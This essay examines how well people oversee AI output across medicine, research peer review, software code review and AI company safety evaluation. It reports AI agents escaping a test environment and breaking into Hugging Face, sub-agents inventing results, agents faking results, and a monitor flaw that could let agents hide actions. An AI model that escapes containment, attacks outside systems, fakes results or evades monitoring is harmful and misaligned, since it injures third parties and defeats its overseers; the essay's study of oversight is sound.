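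Other differences between vignettes and clinics could make AI errors easier or harder to catch. A vignette gives the doctor and the model the same text, but a doctor in a clinic can also see that the patient is sweating, ask another question or wait for a blood test. That should make some errors easier to catch. But clinics are also busier, and the Lahore doctors had over 12 minutes per case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment, found that pathologists relied more on AI suggestions under time pressure.

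One trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help before a consultation with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. But the same result would appear if doctors had ignored the chatbot or if it usually agreed with them. The trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how doctors would have responded to a bad assessment from the chatbot.

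### Losing the skill to disagree

All of these remedies depend on doctors still being able to recognise a wrong answer. Regular use of AI might gradually weaken that ability, and a course on language models would not restore it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools highlight suspicious areas on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at Polish centres before and after they introduced such a tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network reports that the association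 with AI exposure persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). For example, a heavier workload could lower the detection rate without anyone losing a skill. Doctors may also have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill but just as bad for the patient.

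A later study in Japan had a different result. One hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms between 2021 and 2023, and its doctors' detection rates in the other rooms did not fall. Those who were already good at finding adenomas even improved faster. This study was also observational, and it covered only one hospital. Doctors in both countries kept doing many examinations without AI, so such practice does not obviously explain why detection rates fell in one group and not the other.

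Judging first may be worth keeping for this reason, even though it did not help anyone catch the faulty heart-sound tool. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve diagnostic skill because doctors would still have to make their own diagnosis, though it would take more time per patient. It would also leave a record of each doctor's unaided answers, which a hospital could compare with the eventual diagnoses to find out whether its doctors were getting worse.

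## AI researchers judging AI output in their own field

A 20-hour course gives a doctor only a little technical understanding. AI researchers know far more about how language models fail, and when they use one to help write a paper about AI, they can also judge what it wrote about their subject. Their record therefore helps show whether both kinds of knowledge together are enough for good oversight, and it is mixed. Some have published references to papers that don't exist, while others have found deep flaws in research that an AI agent produced.

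### Invented references at NeurIPS 2025

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in AI research, accepted 5,290 papers for its 2025 meeting, about a quarter of those submitted. Each had at least three reviewers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 invented references in 51 of those papers (53 according to one heading), or about 1 per cent. Shmatko and colleagues say the scan found hundreds of invented references, so 1 per cent is a minimum.

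The software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged any it could not match. A member of GPTZero's machine-learning team then checked every flagged reference by hand (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The company did not count misspellings, dead links or missing page numbers, because people make those mistakes too.

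GPTZero benefits from finding many fake citations. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that the company used the findings to promote its new reference checker. But GPTZero published all 100 references, so anyone can look them up.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented references from the conference by type. Two thirds were complete fabrications, and another 27 had some details wrong. Of the affected papers, 92 per cent contained only one or two invented references, but one paper, on measuring the uncertainty of language models, contained 13.

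The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations in 2025, and that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. At least one case on the list seems to fit that explanation. After GPTZero published its findings, one team said a mistake had occurred in generating a reference in its paper, and supplied the one it had meant. The intended reference had the same first author as the invented one, but a different title and year.

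The board is right that a false reference does not invalidate a proof or an experiment. But GPTZero checked only the references, so nobody knows whether the same papers also contain invented facts. Authors who did not check a model's references may not have checked its other work either.

### Not looking, or not being able to see

The authors may have been unable to recognise the invented references, or may not have looked. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica argues that people who let a model handle their references without checking them either don't understand how LLMs fail or don't prioritise accuracy. Jessica thinks most machine-learning researchers do understand how LLMs fail.

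Some of the fabricated references named their authors as "Firstname Lastname" or "John Doe and Jane Smith", and others had identification numbers ending in XXXX. Readers don't need to know anything about AI to see that these are wrong. Most of the others looked plausible, but an author could have caught them by searching for the title. Another course on hallucination would probably do little for people who already know that models invent references and still don't search for them.

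Some authors may have checked their references before a model introduced errors. Jessica tells of a friend who, shortly before a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that did not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors. A researcher may know that models invent references when asked for sources, but not expect it when asking one to tidy a list. Technical understanding can therefore still help people recognize when they need to check again.

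Reviewers, unlike authors, had not chosen the references and could not be expected to know them all. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, argue that only a reader whose speciality closely matches the cited work is likely to notice an invented reference, and that checking other references by hand is nearly impossible in the time available. They also describe conferences that may reject a late reviewer's own submissions, which gives reviewers a reason to hurry.

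Spot checks by reviewers would not have helped much. Papers at the conferences that Sakai and colleagues studied have about 42 references on average. If one of the 42 is invented and a reviewer checks five at random, the reviewer has a 12 per cent chance of finding it. If three reviewers each did this independently, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that at least one of them would find it. A paper's authors could have checked all 42 in under an hour, at a minute each.

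We can't tell from GPTZero's figures how often AI researchers catch invented references. About 99 per cent of the scanned papers had no confirmed invented references, but some of their authors will have checked a model's references carefully and others will never have used a model for references. We don't know how many authors are in each group, so we can't work out what share of the researchers who were given invented references missed them.

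### Counts at other conferences

Sakai and colleagues independently counted invented references in papers from three leading conferences on language technology. They extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025, used software to find titles missing from the main databases, and checked the suspicious ones by hand. Twenty papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 had at least one invented reference. At the last conference they covered, in late 2025, 3.7 per cent of papers did. These figures are also minimums, because they looked only at references that named certain conferences or a popular site for unpublished papers.

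*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 30 invented references in 14 papers. SIGCSE TS, the conference with the most cases, had 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The people who publish there often teach programming, so they should know how language models behave.

Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that an author took an invented reference straight from a chatbot. Reference managers and Google Scholar can also contain false entries, and authors tend to trust them. Such entries would explain some of the cases, but probably not the rise in affected papers from 20 to 275 in a year.

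Software can do much of the checking, though it cannot replace a person:

| Suspicious references in a paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed invention |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| Two or three | 617 | 113 (18%) |
| Four or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

A conference that rejected every paper with one suspicious reference would be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Most of those references are real, but the checking software misread them or failed to match them. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties and would rather give authors tools to check their references before they submit. Ansari wants conferences to verify references automatically at submission.

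According to Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS and another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), already treat invented references as grounds for rejection. Goldman reported that ICLR hired GPTZero to check future submissions after the company found 50 invented references in papers under review for the 2026 meeting. A commenter under Jessica's post quoted an email in which the organisers of a smaller conference, AISTATS, said they had banned AI-written reviews. They said they had rejected 15 papers they would otherwise have accepted, because one of each paper's authors had broken the ban while serving as a reviewer.

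### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

An author could have caught an invented reference by checking more carefully. But in a 2025 trial, experienced programmers closely reviewed an AI tool's output and still misjudged whether the tool was helping them.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude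 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

If a job took an hour without AI, it took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 48.

They were selective about the AI's code, accepting fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Most said they had made major changes to its code, and they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The quality of their finished work was similar with and without AI. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest.

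The developers could judge a piece of code but not AI's overall effect on their speed. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Some also found the work less tiring with AI, which may have made it feel faster. Like a sepsis alert's miss rate, the effect on speed can be measured only by comparing many results.

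The trial was small, and its participants knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. They were expert programmers but not AI researchers, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The tools they used are long out of date, so the 19 per cent slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programming today. Programmers may still misjudge AI's effect on their speed, even if it no longer slows them down.

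### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

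The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to attract developers. Participants who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

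METR then tried cheaper methods. In one, it took 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff and asked a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI (METR, 2026). The estimates suggested the tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long, depending on the staff member. METR calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is much lower.

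METR (2026) took a third approach, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower figures, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

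METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates. If so, knowing how badly people had misjudged a tool helped them judge it better. But they may also have corrected too far, or done different kinds of work. Only measuring their actual speed could settle this, and METR now finds that hard to do.

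### Two experts grade an AI agent's research

AI researchers did much better when they graded finished work on questions they had studied for months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public. They gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded what the agent wrote, using a conference review form.

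David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute graded a paper on whether adjusting a language model's internal numbers can control its personality. He gave it 2 out of 6, a "reject". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto graded a paper on detecting that a prediction tool has become less accurate on new data. He gave it 1 out of 6, a "strong reject", and said he was absolutely certain.

Nguyen objected mainly to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tested a handful of warning signals from inside the prediction tool, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could be. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He knew from his own research that these signals fail, so he accepted the results but not the conclusion. He also recognised that the agent's proposed alternative was very close to published methods, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described two different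 versions of it.

Africa found a possible circularity in how the agent had measured personality. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. Africa also thought the agent had chosen its traits without a good reason, and that one experiment had failed largely because of the agent's small, homemade training texts.

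To spot these faults, a reader has to know how people normally run such experiments, what others have published and what the results can support. A search wouldn't expose them, because none is a false statement that can be looked up. In AI research, technical understanding and domain expertise largely overlap, so this case can't show how much each contributed to spotting the faults.

Despite their criticisms, both reviewers were impressed by the agent's literature review, and Nguyen praised its honesty about its limitations. Africa thought one result was significant because it contradicted what researchers would have expected. Distinguishing a paper's sound parts from its unsound ones is better evidence of a reviewer's competence than a low score alone.

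The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own review tool did not recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds. But it mixed the fatal problems with many trivial ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts also judged which faults mattered most.

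### What made good judging possible

Africa and Nguyen had advantages over an ordinary NeurIPS reviewer. They had already worked on the same question for months, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days. Ordinary reviewers often assess work outside their speciality, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021 the conference had two committees review the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

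The two experts also had a clear task. A review form asked them to score quality, clarity, significance and originality separately and to give reasons, so their job was to find faults. Neither had built the agent or needed its paper to succeed. The NeurIPS authors had good reason to want their own papers finished, and for an author who asks a model to format references, checking the list is one more chore before the deadline.

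Even so, neither review mentions checking that the agent's references existed. Both reviewers may have checked and found nothing to report, but experts who concentrate on a paper's reasoning could easily overlook an invented reference. Explicit instructions to check can help catch simpler errors like these. Some of the agents delegated work to other agents, and the researchers found five cases in which those other agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

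The study has important weaknesses as a test of human judgement. The two experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both also helped write the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team published the reviews so that others can check them.

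The agents also produced no good papers, so we know that two experts rejected two papers with serious faults, but not whether they would have accepted a sound one. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper, and the same is true of the human reviewers. A fairer test would mix good and bad papers and hide who wrote them, though it would be difficult to hide authorship from experts on the exact question.

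The experts were also better at judging the finished papers than many specialists were at predicting how AI would perform. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy what they expected. Nine thought an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but the agents handled all of the engineering except one software fault, which the researchers had to fix. In METR's first trial, machine-learning experts had made the opposite mistake and expected far too much of AI.

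Expert grading is too slow to use on everything an agent produces. Each of the two papers cost less than $1,500 in model usage, while grading it properly required days of work by someone who had already spent months on the question. A laboratory could afford to have agents write many such papers, but it would soon run out of people qualified to grade them.

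## AI companies supervising the agents that write their code

An expert needed several days to properly grade one research paper written by an AI agent. AI companies are short of expert time every day, because their engineers now hand much of their own work to the company's models. These engineers understand both software and how language models fail, so they should have the knowledge to supervise the agents. But they can't read everything the agents write. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's systems, and OpenAI realised only afterwards.

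### How much work the companies hand over

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May. The Next Web repeated that figure in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but The Decoder headlined its article on the same essay *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50 per cent.

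These percentages are not comparable because each company defines and measures its own. One may count lines of code while another counts whole changes, and each can decide whether a line still counts as AI-written after an engineer has rewritten half of it.

AI's effect on the speed of research is even harder to measure. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that AI was making its work go at least 1.5 times as fast, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on a later investigation by METR. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range from 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. METR based this partly on an index of model capabilities, which is safer than asking engineers how much faster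 they feel, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

### The oversight gap

If AI does more of the work in AI research, people may need to do more checking or less. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company's capacity for oversight includes its staff's expertise, time and monitoring tools. A company with plenty of reviewers can still have an oversight gap if it skips reviews to save money.

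Automation could make supervision easier. Agents that write routine code give researchers more time for checking and produce detailed logs. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. Better models may make fewer mistakes than people.

But agents also produce more work to check, and their mistakes may be harder to spot. Researchers who stop writing code could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it, much as doctors who rely on AI to spot growths might lose the ability to spot them without it. If a company then employs fewer researchers, it has fewer people to check the work.

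Chan and colleagues don't say how much oversight a company should have, because people disagree about how much time and money it is worth. Instead, they propose ways to track changes in oversight. The most direct is to record the share of AI-written work that turns out to be defective at each level of human review. They expect this to take companies more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend. It could also mislead, because a sensible company sends its riskiest code changes to its most careful reviewers. Reviewed code might then have more known defects than unreviewed code even if the reviews worked well.

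Another proposal avoids that problem. A company would instruct an agent to sabotage work in a sealed copy of its systems, and would count how often the agent's overseers noticed. As in the Lahore trials with doctors, the testers would know which outputs were wrong.

### Three times as many changes to review

The best data on what happens to code review when AI writes more of the code come from a business software company, not an AI company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, it labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written.

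The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Applying the published shares to these totals gives a rough picture of where the extra changes went:

| What happened to each change | Per 100 changes at the start | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
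| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on roughly three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Automated reviewers took up much of the extra work, and the share of changes they checked rose from 19 to about 84 per cent.

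Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault, so a weakness that nobody triggers for a year would not appear in these figures. He and colleagues see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

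These reviewers were experienced programmers looking at their own company's code. They were no less knowledgeable in 2025, so a lack of time explains why their reviews became less thorough. Anthropic seems to have reached the same limit. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there as Claude writes more code.

Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. This should ensure that someone able to find faults reviews each change and that a named person is answerable for it. It also gives extra work to a small group with other duties. If their load doubles as it did in He and colleagues' study, they could end up approving more changes without comment. Judging the rule's effect would require error figures from before and after Amazon introduced it, including how many faults the senior engineers caught.

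### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. It had designed the tests to be isolated from the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got online and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had not released was mainly responsible.

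OpenAI could have found the problem much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the break-in emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| Weeks before the break-in | OpenAI misses some warning signs and fails to act on others |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |

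CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* gives the May date, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the missed warnings. Both articles draw on OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face also responded to the attack before OpenAI did. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, but Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned through that exchange that it was responsible.

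OpenAI has described other incidents in which its models reached the public internet while outside organisations were testing them. OpenAI says Irregular, a security company, had intended its tests to be isolated. The UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access so that its tests would be more like a real attack.

The problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two counts come from different people with different purposes, and no court has yet tested California's allegation.

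### Which knowledge was missing

The obvious gap concerned the test environment, which OpenAI believed was isolated. Anyone who believed that had little reason to watch for attacks on other companies. A network security specialist, even one who knew nothing about training language models, could have tested that belief by trying to break out of the environment.

But better isolation would not have been enough. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) as of security. Outside researchers similarly warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that stronger security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. For example, when testers at the AI Security Institute deliberately allow a model internet access, safety depends on predicting what the model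 will do with it.

OpenAI had some of that knowledge of the model, or at least the records to get it from, since the behaviour had been forming for two months. According to Axios, the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. More expertise might have helped staff notice the signs they missed. Where staff recognised a sign and nobody acted, the problem was more likely priorities or authority.

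Hugging Face could see that someone was inside its systems and knew what normal use of them looked like, but presumably it could not tell at first that the intruder was another company's experiment. OpenAI knew which experiments it was running but could not see inside Hugging Face's systems. Neither company alone could have worked out everything that had happened, so a standing arrangement to exchange reports of suspicious activity might have helped more than training either company's staff.

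### Letting outsiders investigate

OpenAI asked the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident. They published a 91-page report in August alongside OpenAI's own 37-page account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period included many of the key events, but not May, when the behaviour emerged, or the weeks in which OpenAI overlooked warnings. The two organisations could explain how the agents worked together much better than why OpenAI had not stopped them.

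METR has since asked AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would move the choice of what to examine, and over what period, away from the company under investigation.

In a second, more practical exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI's engineers had built the system and had every opportunity to test it, yet two visitors found new faults within three weeks. The visitors had time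 set aside for finding faults and no stake in the system working, though they probably understood language models no better than the builders did.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two organisations could not reveal where it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

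### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wanted them to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

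There is a reasonable case for evaluating AI models before they are finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that seeks this kind of work, but the dates support its argument, as the main model involved was for internal use only.

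Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may share information with its members as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

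Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

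OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms from the parties' statements:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
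| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run; the parties have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI accepted.

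By December 2026, the companies had partly carried out the pledges. METR's team had been at Anthropic since October. At OpenAI, the summer's monitoring review was complete, but the four new assessments had produced no final reports. Apollo's four-month assessment could not end before mid-March 2027. Transluce's six-week visit, if it started after *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, would last until at least late December.

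METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can achieve. METR had not expected a large acceleration and changed its view, which suggests that it learned something inside the company that outsiders could not easily have worked out. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, as well as some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have to take part of METR's reasoning on trust.

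### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has also called for developers to prepare safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It breaks that conclusion into smaller claims that people can check individually.

If OpenAI had written one for its July tests, an essential claim would have been that the agents could not reach the internet. Engineers shared that assumption, but somebody would then have had to defend it. A sceptical reader could have asked what evidence supported it and whether anyone had tried to disprove it.

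A company could still leave a crucial claim out of its safety case. If nobody there had imagined agents attacking an outside firm, the case might not have mentioned it. A case written before training also has to rely on evidence from earlier models. Behaviour that emerges halfway through a run, as the agents' did in May, could make the case obsolete unless someone is responsible for updating it.

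Outside evaluators could help with both problems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo's OpenAI pilot tests four such claims, the first being that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers. Transluce will also see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Giving evaluators specific claims to test is more useful than giving them general access, provided they can also ask why a claim is missing.

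### Relying on the company for access

Evaluators can find only what the company gives them access to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

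That objection fits the Hugging Face incident well. An evaluator with access to a model and its training data might discover that the model misbehaves, but would probably need to read staff messages or have a frank conversation with staff to learn that they had seen warnings and done nothing.

OpenAI decides which employees may speak freely to Apollo's team, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

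Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said these conditions fell short of Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". The three may judge OpenAI harshly because it fired them, but they also know what evaluators would need to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

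Gyges objects to the arrangement, even at Anthropic. He argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, which an accountant auditing a business would have to avoid, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A month later, Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of his complaint by giving up any veto over publication. They do not give METR the power to stop a training run or to stay if Anthropic wants it to leave. In the scheme of Sterz and colleagues, the evaluators have gained epistemic access but very little causal power.

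They do have some influence through publicity, since a company that expelled METR after a critical report would have to explain itself. That depends on the public and other companies caring. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners have the law behind them.

The number of evaluators is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that evaluators with an employee's access would also have as much to read as an employee, and a small team could spend most of its time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed Anthropic's announcement as the kind of oversight that people had been asking for.

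Two visitors found real faults in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, so even a small team is worth having. But it can check only a sample of the agents' work, and if the agents' output triples while the team stays at six, the share it can examine by hand will fall by two thirds. Evaluators could use AI to read more, as the software company did with its automated reviewers, but they would then need to test those tools too.

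## Independent model checking in banks

METR's team at Anthropic can publish what it finds but cannot stop a training run. Staff who check models inside large US banks often have more power. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks to have every model tested by experts who had not built it and to let risk-control staff restrict its use. Bankers know this document, the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Regulators replaced it in April 2026.

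The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and work out how much capital they need. The regulators worried that a model might contain an error, and that a bank might use a sound model for a purpose it didn't suit.

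### Three separate jobs

Developers build a model, test it and document it. The business unit that uses the model is accountable for its performance. Validators check the work of both. They generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Internal auditors check that the validators are doing their job.

The regulators did not expect a model's users to criticize it reliably. A lending department whose model makes its loans look safe has little reason to question the model, and may take good results as proof that it works.

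They called the kind of review they wanted effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on three conditions:

- Incentives: validators work separately from developers, and the bank rewards them for the quality of their criticism.
- Competence: validators understand modelling and know the line of business that uses the model.
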